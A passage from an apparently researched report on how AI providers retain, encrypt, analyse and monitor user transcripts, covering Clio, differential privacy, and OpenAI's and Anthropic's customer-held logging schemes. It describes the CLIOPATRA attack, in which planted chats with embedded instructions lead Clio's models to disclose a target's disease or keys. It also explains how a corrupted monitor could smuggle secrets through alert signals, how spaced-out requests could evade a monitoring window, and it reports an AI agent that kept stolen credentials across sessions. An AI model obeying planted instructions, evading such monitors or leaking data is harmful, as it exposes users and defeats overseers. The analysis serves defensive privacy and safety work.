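3. It keeps the key in a separate system.
4. After 30 days, it destroys every copy of the key.

After a company deletes the encryption key, the encrypted text may still be in dozens of backups, but a thief would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to read it. Deleting the key also works for immutable backups, because the company doesn't need to change them.

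If the company encrypts each day's transcripts with a single key, it has to delete them all at once. It could not delete one user's transcripts early on request, and it would have to copy flagged transcripts and encrypt them with another key before the 30 days ended. A separate key for each transcript solves both problems. A million 32-byte keys a day would take up 32 megabytes, so a month's keys would fit in under a gigabyte.

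Destroying the encryption key does not make transcripts unreadable if a copy of the key survives. If the provider backs up its key store and keeps those backups for 90 days, the transcripts remain readable for 90 days longer than planned. Destroying the key also doesn't protect text that was copied out of the encrypted store earlier, such as a passage in a training set, a reviewer's notes or an engineering log like the one DeepSeek left open. While the key still exists, an intruder who controls the software that decrypts transcripts can read them all. Outsiders cannot directly check that a company destroyed every copy of the key, so they mostly have to trust the company or an auditor.

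A customer who controls the encryption key can cut off access without waiting for the provider, but companies differ in what these keys cover. OpenAI applies customers' keys to application state, such as saved conversations. Anthropic offers eligible organisations keys for the text it retains from covered models. Google Cloud does not use customers' keys for its abuse-monitoring logs, so if the hospital revoked its key, Google could still read any prompts in those logs. This prevents customers from destroying evidence by revoking a key, but it also leaves them dependent on Google's deletion schedule.

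### Legal duties to delete and to keep

European data protection law limits how long companies may store personal data but does not set a number of days. Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. Under Article 5(2), companies must be able to show that they comply. A provider that keeps transcripts for 30 days to detect misuse would therefore need a reason for 30 days rather than 7, and the obvious evidence would be measurements of how long misuse takes to discover. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions where the law requires the company to keep it or where someone needs it for a legal claim.

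Article 12 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or the triage of emergency patients, must be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both articles allow other EU or national law, especially data protection law, to set a different period.

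These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The two laws conflict less than the gap between six months and the usual 30 days suggests, because Article 12 requires a record of events but generally not the full text of every conversation. A hospital that used a model for emergency triage could record the time, the model version, the urgency score and the name of the nurse who checked it, keep that record for six months, and delete the conversation sooner. If it kept all the text for six months and cited the AI Act as the reason, a data protection authority could reasonably ask why the shorter record was not enough.

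Two American states require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, gives them 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. These deadlines do not determine how long companies must keep ordinary transcripts. They start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that deletes its transcripts early may have fewer incidents to report because it discovers fewer.

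18 U.S.C. § 2258A(h) requires providers to preserve reported child sexual abuse material for one year, about twelve times the usual retention period. This requirement covers the contents of the report, so it does not justify keeping a customer's unrelated conversations for a year. A court can impose a much broader duty, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

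## Privacy-preserving analytics

Privacy-preserving analytics is meant to show a company what its users do as a group, without anyone reading individual conversations. Analysts might learn that requests for fake product reviews doubled in a month, but not what the hospital's developer typed.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its main steps:

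1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language or what the user wanted. For open-ended facets, a small model reads each conversation and answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each answer into an embedding, and an algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar embeddings.
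3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads 50 answers from the cluster, and 50 from just outside it for contrast, then writes a name and a two-sentence description.
5. **Check.** Another model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

The first step might summarise the 40,000-character hospital transcript as "The user asked for help repairing a script that imports medical records." This summary omits all three sensitive passages. A later step might group it with hundreds of others in a cluster named "Fix data import scripts".

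Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. The imaginary provider would therefore pay about $490 a day to analyse a million short chats, and several times as much for long agent transcripts.

To measure accuracy, Clio's developers had a model write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Accuracy fell to 84% on chats about harmful subjects, which matter most to a safety team. The developers partly blame the test data, because the model tended to be evasive about such subjects.

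They also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. A model rated how easily each text could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries from the first step and none of the final cluster descriptions. The rating model had scored 98% on a separate test, but it was checking text written by other models and would miss any private information that they all fail to recognise.

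Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, found a privacy failure that requires no attacker. They collected over 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. The detection rate of 12 models was 20 to 40% lower for these names than for more recognisable ones. Clio's models can also mistake a user's instruction to the chatbot, such as to keep a word exactly as written, for an instruction to them. When chats contained such instructions, Clio was up to four times as likely to overlook the unusual names. The failure mostly affects people whose names the models rarely encounter.

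### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outsiders. In 2026, teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it, and altered or removed less than 5% in each study.

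Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in every conversation. An auditor who received only the totals could greatly overestimate how often problems occur.

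### What a minimum cluster size protects

Clio withholds categories below a minimum size to avoid describing what one person did, but readers can sometimes work out what it withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a study that sorts 100 conversations by whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high. If the study withholds the high category but reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, readers can tell that one conversation was high.

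A minimum size also does little if the descriptions quote users. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 invented conversations. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, they leaked planted strings from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Dropping clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and redacting known patterns together stopped the measured leaks, but also cut published clusters from 54 to 32. The redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Clio's models paraphrase, so the experiment is mainly relevant to companies that build a cruder version.

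Paraphrasing does not stop a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit Clio's minimum cluster size. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and the attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn their disease. The attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the one this person probably had. Clio publishes a description of the cluster only if the real chat joins them and brings the total to 50. The planted chats also contain instructions that lead Clio's models to name the disease in the description.

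The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, without its final privacy check. They used 100 invented medical chats as targets, mixed with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection. An attacker who guessed the disease without seeing Clio's output was right 22% of the time. A more cautious attacker answered only when the description clearly matched the target:

| Models running Clio | Diseases the attacker got right | Targets for which the cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were right |
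|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The 65% figure comes from tests with Qwen, although Clio's instructions were written for Claude. With Claude models and 100,000 chats instead of 1,000, the cautious attacker learned the disease of only 2% of the targets, despite knowing five symptoms. However, those answers were all correct, and 2% of a large population can be many people.

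Clio's privacy check would not have caught these disclosures. The researchers ran it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none. More than half got the highest privacy rating, because the checking model treated age, gender and illness as too general to identify anyone.

The same method can extract credentials. In a test on 100 coding chats, the attacker recovered a 24-character key from 56 of them. The test conditions favoured the attacker because each chat included an instruction for the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which probably helped the key get through Clio's first step.

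Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It draws a random sample of conversations for each study and announces the dates only afterwards. Outside privacy researchers at Imperial College London tested the release by trying for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

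Random sampling is a strong defence against planted chats. Suppose the imaginary provider draws 250,000 conversations from a month's 30 million, or one in 120. An attacker would have to plant about 5,900 chats for 49 of them to be drawn, and the target's chat would still have a one in 120 chance of being drawn. But the provider would lose this protection if it analysed every conversation. Annamalai and colleagues also object that the programme gives outside researchers, or people they know, advance knowledge of a study's design and a possible motive to plant chats.

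### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces these rules of thumb with a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. The software usually achieves this by adding random noise. Let M be the software, x a dataset, x′ the same dataset with one person's data added or removed, and E any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair:

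Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon), the privacy parameter, means stronger protection. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and is zero in the example below.

Suppose 40 users asked about diabetes this week, and the provider counts each user once. With ε = 1, it adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4, so the provider might publish 41. About 95% of the time, the noise changes the count by less than 3.

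If one user had not asked, the true count would have been 39, and the probability of any particular published result would have changed by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour was among the 40 could therefore become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, so they cannot get around it by planting 49 chats.

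The protection weakens if the same person appears in the data many times. If each user could add ten to the count, the provider would need ten times as much noise to give the same protection. Privacy loss also adds up across releases. Thirty daily counts with ε = 1 give a total ε of up to 30 for someone who appears every day, and a bound of e³⁰, about ten trillion, is practically no guarantee.

### Google's provably private insights

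*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that Google uses for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of permitted processing steps. A key service releases the decryption key only to those steps, which run inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates data from the machine's operator.

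Inside the hardware, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise, with ε = 1 for each user. Only the noisy counts leave the hardware. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) explains that outsiders can verify that all the data stays inside such hardware and that the software adds noise to everything it releases.

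Clio's privacy depends on its models following instructions, but the noise in Google's system protects users even if the language model behaves badly. If a Google employee asked the model to count recordings in which a particular politician discusses a divorce, the true count might be 0 or 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would largely hide the difference.

The drawback is that Google gets counts only for categories chosen in advance, whereas Clio can reveal unexpected uses because its models write new descriptions for whatever clusters appear.

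### Differentially private versions of Clio

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, tried to combine Clio's open-ended clusters with a formal privacy guarantee. Their system adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

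They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The privacy parameters below are the sums over all the steps:

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at its loosest private setting and 300 at its strictest. Even at the strictest setting, one conversation can make a result up to about 150 times more likely, so Urania lost most of the topics without reaching a strong privacy guarantee.

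Language-model judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but this result deserves little weight. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system put the question under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an observer could tell from the descriptions that the data included one sensitive chat. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the non-private system. Both are close to guessing, so the test was too weak to show much difference. Annamalai and colleagues' attack was a harder test. The cautious attacker's answers were always right against Clio, but against Urania they were right only 15 to 51% of the time with ε = 25, depending on the model, and 58 to 100% of the time with ε = 50. A formal guarantee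 with ε = 25 is almost meaningless, but the noise still made this attack much less reliable.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has hundreds. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) addresses this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees and leaves out most others because they lack such guarantees. Google has also begun using Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people ask Nano Banana, Google's image model, to create or edit pictures.

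### A campaign run from three accounts

Suppose that 12 of the million conversations the imaginary provider receives that day come from three accounts planning attacks on hospitals. If those 12 formed their own cluster, a minimum of 50 accounts per cluster would remove it. More probably, k-means would place them in a large cluster about network administration, and the description would not mention them. Lowering the minimum to three would keep a separate cluster, but Clio would then publish what three particular accounts had been doing, which the minimum is meant to prevent. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare misuse.

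Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how reliably a provider can detect a small group of users. With ε = 1 for each user, three accounts can make any result at most e³, or about 20, times more likely. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off on a day when the three accounts are inactive. On a day when they are active, the chance is at most about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Better software could not raise this limit, because any system that reliably detected three people would break the privacy guarantee.

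A campaign with 1,000 accounts, however, could raise a count by 1,000, and noise of 1.4 would not hide that. A company can also use totals to find where its safety classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with a separate harm score for each cluster. The classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on résumés and conversations about the game Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Engineers could use these findings to improve the classifiers without knowing who wrote the conversations.

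### Tracing a cluster back to accounts

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio for investigations, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and they can link clusters to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised people can see the results. Anthropic excludes some customers' conversations, including those of customers with zero data retention.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and banned them. Authorised staff review a suspicious cluster, and can read the conversations in it, before Anthropic takes such action.

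| | Clio for research | Clio for safety | Google's Recorder system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No | No, it adds noise |
| Links to accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and the public if Anthropic releases them | A few authorised staff | The app's developers |
| Could reveal a three-account campaign | No | Possibly | No |

The safety version is a search tool with access controls, though it shares a name and most of its steps with the research version. As with any oversight log, the privacy of the people whose conversations it searches depends on who has access and what they do with it. It might still miss the three accounts if their conversations fell into a large, ordinary cluster. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters secret because an attacker could use it to estimate how much activity would go unnoticed.

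The two versions can work together. When a research study finds misuse, Anthropic passes the totals to its safety team. The team then knows what kind of misuse exists and roughly how common it is, but needs a separate investigation to identify who is responsible.

### The text must exist during the analysis

All these systems protect only the output of the analysis. A model still has to read the conversations, so the provider must have them in readable form at that point. Clio reads stored conversations, and a thief who copied them would get the same text whether or not Anthropic had run Clio. A court can also insist on the originals, as one did when OpenAI offered classifier results in place of most of the 20 million conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not address the risk of collecting so much data in one place.

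Privacy-preserving analytics needs the text to exist only briefly, and only where staff cannot reach it. In Google's system, a transcript leaves the phone encrypted, and the server can decrypt it only inside isolated hardware, though Lagzdin and Ramage admit that current hardware has known weaknesses. A provider could also analyse each day's transcripts that night and then delete them. The hypothetical provider would then hold at most about a million transcripts for this purpose, compared with 30 million under its usual retention rule.

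Once a provider deletes the conversations, analysts can no longer use them to answer new questions. The provider could keep the short summaries from Clio's first step for this, but these are sensitive too. When Annamalai and colleagues had a Claude model summarise their 100 invented medical chats under Clio's privacy instructions, 49 of the summaries still revealed the disease and 22 revealed the patient's age. A provider that deletes the conversations should also delete the summaries once it has counted them.

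## Customer-held logs and automated review

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to a design in which a business customer stores the transcripts and software checks them for misuse. The provider's employees do not see the text, and the software sends only a short alert. Both systems grew out of a dispute over whether Anthropic could insist on storing what businesses sent to its most capable models.

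### The dispute over the 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days so it could compare interactions over time. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Anthropic explained that these organisations had to turn on retention for each workspace (a separately configured part of an account) where they wanted to use the new models. Their other workspaces kept ZDR.

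Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have held a copy of the questions.

The GDPR limits data storage but does not forbid it, so CX Today goes too far in writing that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data violates the regulation. Customers raised more practical objections with Anthropic. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Many firms must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. They accepted that a person should check flagged text,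 but wanted that person to be one of their own trained staff.

In the August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic described the rule as especially risky for its business "if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to monitor related interactions and still offer ZDR. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts.

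EFS was not ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models in the meantime. For nearly three months, those customers could use the models with neither the 30-day store nor its replacement, although the August risk report had called the 30-day rule essential. Anthropic limited the offer to customers' internal business applications, excluded the Mythos models, kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the offer after misuse. It evidently judged that a bank's own staff posed less risk than the public. That is reasonable, but it means that storage was not essential for every customer.

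By December 2026, both replacements were in use, though neither was available to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's buyers' guide, *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described the release as a public beta. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft Foundry to follow, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The 30-day rule still applies to customers who have neither EFS nor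 the temporary ZDR offer.

### A request under Private Safety Processing

Suppose the hospital has ZDR with PSP, and its developer asks the model to repair the import script. Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, together with OpenAI's preview, gives this sequence:

1. A safety classifier checks the prompt and the answer.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text.
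3. The system writes the encrypted record to the hospital's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The hospital must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions.
6. If it finds one, OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the hospital receives the full alert.

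OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the hospital's account. The hospital investigates using the records in its own systems. If it wants to appeal, or to show that the work was legitimate, it can send OpenAI the relevant text.

Under step 2, the hospital stores only some of its traffic. Suppose it is one of 1,000 equal customers of the imaginary provider and produces 1,000 transcripts a day. If the classifier refers one of these and the sampling rule picks another 1%, the hospital stores about 11 a day, or 330 over 30 days, compared with 30,000 if it had to store everything.

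The smaller store is better for privacy but could miss the slow attacks that PSP is meant to catch. In the earlier example, a user asked three harmless-looking questions about a hospital's network over nine days. If the classifier referred none of them, the chance that independent 1% sampling would save all three would be one in a million. Sampling whole accounts would raise it to one in 100. It would be better for the classifier to refer anything mildly suspicious. Brown and colleagues' monitor, which judged each user's most suspicious prompts together, suggests this can work, but every extra referral makes the store larger.

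### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

With EFS, the hospital's prompts and answers go into its own Amazon or Google storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the text is there, so one of them must hold it briefly beforehand. Automated systems then analyse what Anthropic calls a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's credentials.

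When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the hospital's security team can fetch from its storage or load into the system that already collects its security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up itself. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company also runs the monitoring software, and the data stays in its environment.

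Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is. A 30-day window would cover all three questions about the hospital's network, but a seven-day window would never contain both the first and the last. Anthropic may be withholding the length deliberately, because an attacker who knew it could space out requests so that they never fell within the same window.

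A customer can also use EFS without turning on all of its protections, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that the customer has to turn on. A supplier that tells the hospital it "uses EFS" has therefore not said where the text is stored or who may read it. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and transfer the data.

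| | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored | Exchanges that the classifier refers or the sampling rule picks | Prompts and answers |
| Place | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Operator of the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, AWS or Google |
| Recipient of a flag | Customer, with a category and severity for OpenAI | Customer |
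| Response to a false alarm | Customer can appeal to OpenAI and share text | Customer's staff can clear it |

Anthropic's announcement does not describe an appeal for cases in which Anthropic itself restricts a customer's account.

### Who can use the keys

Both companies offer customer-managed encryption keys. The monitoring software still has to decrypt the text, so these keys don't limit decryption to the customer.

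OpenAI's key-management service for businesses shows how this usually works. The customer creates a key in a cloud company's key service and gives OpenAI a role with permission to encrypt and decrypt. When OpenAI's software needs some text, it sends a request to the key service, which decrypts it. The key never leaves that service, so OpenAI never possesses it, but its software can use the key until the customer withdraws permission. Convective writes that OpenAI's own key is not enough to decrypt PSP records if the customer has turned on customer-managed keys.

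A thief who copied the encrypted storage would get nothing readable, but one who took control of the monitoring software, or an employee who could change it, might be able to read whatever the software can. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the same distinction between promises about what employees can see and promises about what a company's systems can see.

In August, OpenAI also described a version for customers who did not want to run their own storage. OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controlled. Its staff would have no copy of the keys and so could not read the text. OpenAI's current developer documentation describes a weaker protection called Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps customers' text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable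 law". The passage does not mention customer-held keys.

The exception for legal requirements suggests that OpenAI can decrypt these logs. If only the hospital could authorise decryption, OpenAI could not promise to give a court readable text without the hospital's help. The version with customer-held keys may still be coming, since Convective described it as under development at the end of September. Until OpenAI offers it, a customer who chooses OpenAI's storage should assume that OpenAI is able to decrypt the text and that a rule stops its employees from reading it.

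Safety Retention is a separate arrangement that does allow human review. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the three as follows:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Can OpenAI's staff read it? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | Only if the customer shares it | Approved customers who set up storage |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model and tells the customer in advance |
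| Safety Retention | OpenAI's logs | Yes, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity |

The exception for images of suspected child abuse applies to all three. Under the documentation, OpenAI does not have to suspect a customer of anything to apply Private Retention, so a hospital that has done nothing wrong could lose ZDR on a new model. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement may keep sending patient data under either form of retention, so under Safety Retention, OpenAI's reviewers could read patient records in a flagged transcript.

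### Proving which software reads the text

The customer needs some assurance that the monitoring software does only what the provider promised. A trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware that Google uses for Recorder, can supply part of it by proving which code it is running. The proof is called remote attestation. For the hospital, it could work like this:

1. The processor loads the monitoring program into protected memory and computes a hash of it, known as a measurement.
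2. The hospital's key service sends the program a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the public key with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the version the hospital approved.
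5. If they match, the service encrypts the transcript key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program inside the protected memory can decrypt it.
6. The program reads the transcripts and releases a category and a severity.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old proof. If someone changes even one character of the program, the measurement changes and the hospital's key service does not send the key.

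Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so the hospital, or someone it trusts, still has to examine the code. A narrow output limits the damage if that examination misses something. If each signal combines one of 16 categories with one of four severities, there are 64 combinations, and a signal carries six bits. A corrupted monitor that hid stolen text in its signals would need about 40 of them to leak the hospital's cloud key but only five to leak a patient's nine-digit number, so the limit protects long secrets better than short ones.

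Updates are a harder problem because a provider may want to change its monitor within hours of learning about a new attack, and every change produces a new measurement. If the hospital approves each version automatically, it will also approve a malicious one, but reviewing each version for two weeks would delay the response to new attacks by that long. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems, along with incidents, appeals and the question of which components a customer has to trust (description of a conference talk, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). He argues that attestation and encryption can still give stronger guarantees than a written policy.

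Meta uses a similar system, built on trusted execution environments, to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it and reported 28 issues, of which Meta had fully fixed 16 before launch. One issue was that the software loaded settings after the hardware had computed the hash that users' phones checked, so an insider could have changed how the program behaved without changing the hash.

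NCC Group, another security firm, examined Google's Private AI Compute, which processes requests from phones in isolated hardware. The system uses a relay to hide users' network addresses, but NCC Group found that the timing of messages through it could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once. NCC Group concluded that the design protects users well unless Google, as a whole organisation, decides to expose their data.

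That conclusion matters for customer-held logs, because the hospital mainly wants protection from the provider as an organisation. The audits are also encouraging in one respect, because outsiders found and reported the flaws. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions trusted execution environments, and neither company had published an independent audit when it announced its plans.

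OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* treated that paper as the real test of the company's claims. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to it for the details of Private Retention. Anthropic has a white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls that protect it, but wrote it for the 30-day rule, under which Anthropic or a cloud company held the text. A customer deciding whether to trust EFS instead needs to know how the monitoring software gets access to the customer's storage.

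### Stolen accounts and dishonest customers

Anthropic presents EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with state-of-the-art misuse detection. How true this is depends on whether the customer is the victim of the misuse or the one committing it.

Suppose a thief steals the hospital developer's login and uses the model to prepare an attack. The hospital wants to catch the thief, has the transcripts, and can ask the developer whether the requests were genuine, so its staff may well settle the case faster than a reviewer at Anthropic could. The same is true if an agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into one of the hospital's own databases. Stolen credentials were among Anthropic's main reasons for storing text, and a customer-held log is nearly as useful against them as one held by Anthropic.

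If the customer is a front company that criminals set up to get access to the model, the criminals receive the alert that is supposed to expose them. They can also delete the records, because they control the storage, and stop the software from reading anything, because they control the key. A dishonest administrator at a legitimate hospital could do some of this too.

The companies have partial answers. Both offer these arrangements only to organisations they consider eligible, which should exclude many front companies. OpenAI forbids customers to delete PSP records early, and its index should show when a record is missing, though not what it contained. OpenAI also receives its own signal, so the criminals cannot suppress an alert by ignoring it. If OpenAI becomes suspicious, it can move the customer to Safety Retention. Its staff can then read text from that point on, but they cannot recover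 records the customer has already destroyed.

If Anthropic loses access to a customer-held log, it can treat that as a warning and block the account. Its real-time classifiers still check each request, whoever holds the log. The weakness of this arrangement is that flags go to the customer. If Anthropic does not also receive them, a front company could keep operating after an alert until something else exposed it. A provider could fix this by keeping a copy of each flag's category and severity, as OpenAI does, without seeing any text.

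### What a category can justify

A signal may justify starting an inquiry without providing enough information to decide it. In the earlier example, ten intruders and 500 security staff asked the same three questions about a hospital's network. If every account produced a signal with the same category and severity, OpenAI could only block all 510 accounts or let the intruders continue.

OpenAI could instead ask each customer to explain. Honest customers would then have to send transcripts to clear their names, so the 500 innocent users would lose the most privacy. The intruders could send an edited transcript, which OpenAI could detect only if it had recorded a hash or commitment before the dispute began.

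Anthropic's approach suits this example better because a customer's security team knows which accounts belong to its own members. But it requires more trained reviewers. If the imaginary provider's software flags 1,000 transcripts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, about 21 full-time reviewers could handle them centrally. If 1,000 customers split the work evenly, each would need a trained person for ten minutes a day. The large banks that advised Anthropic already employ such people, but a small clinic may not, and its alerts could go unread.

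Sanchit Vir Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. OpenAI replies that the customer is better placed to judge because it has the full alert and the surrounding records. That argument is convincing for honest customers with competent staff, but it does not help OpenAI decide about other customers.

### Attacks that involve several customers

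Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Pogorelec, an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If the attackers had worked through a single customer's account, that customer's log would have contained the whole sequence, and EFS might have caught it.

If the attackers had used accounts at five customers, each customer's log would have held only part of the evidence. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could have compared the five sets of transcripts, at least for customers who used its own platform. EFS gives Anthropic's software access to each customer's data, but Anthropic has not said whether the software may compare one customer's text with another's. A bank would have good reason to object to such comparisons. For customers who use Amazon or Google,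 the cloud company operates the monitoring, so evidence of a campaign spread across several platforms would also be divided among several operators.

OpenAI is in a slightly better position because it receives signals from all its customers, but a category such as "cyber misuse" is little help in telling whether two accounts are working together. More detailed signals would help. For example, the software could send a keyed hash of the name of each server under attack, and OpenAI could look for matches without learning the names. But each added detail gives OpenAI more information about its customers, and detecting some useful clues, such as a similar style of prompt, would require embeddings, which can reveal much of the text.

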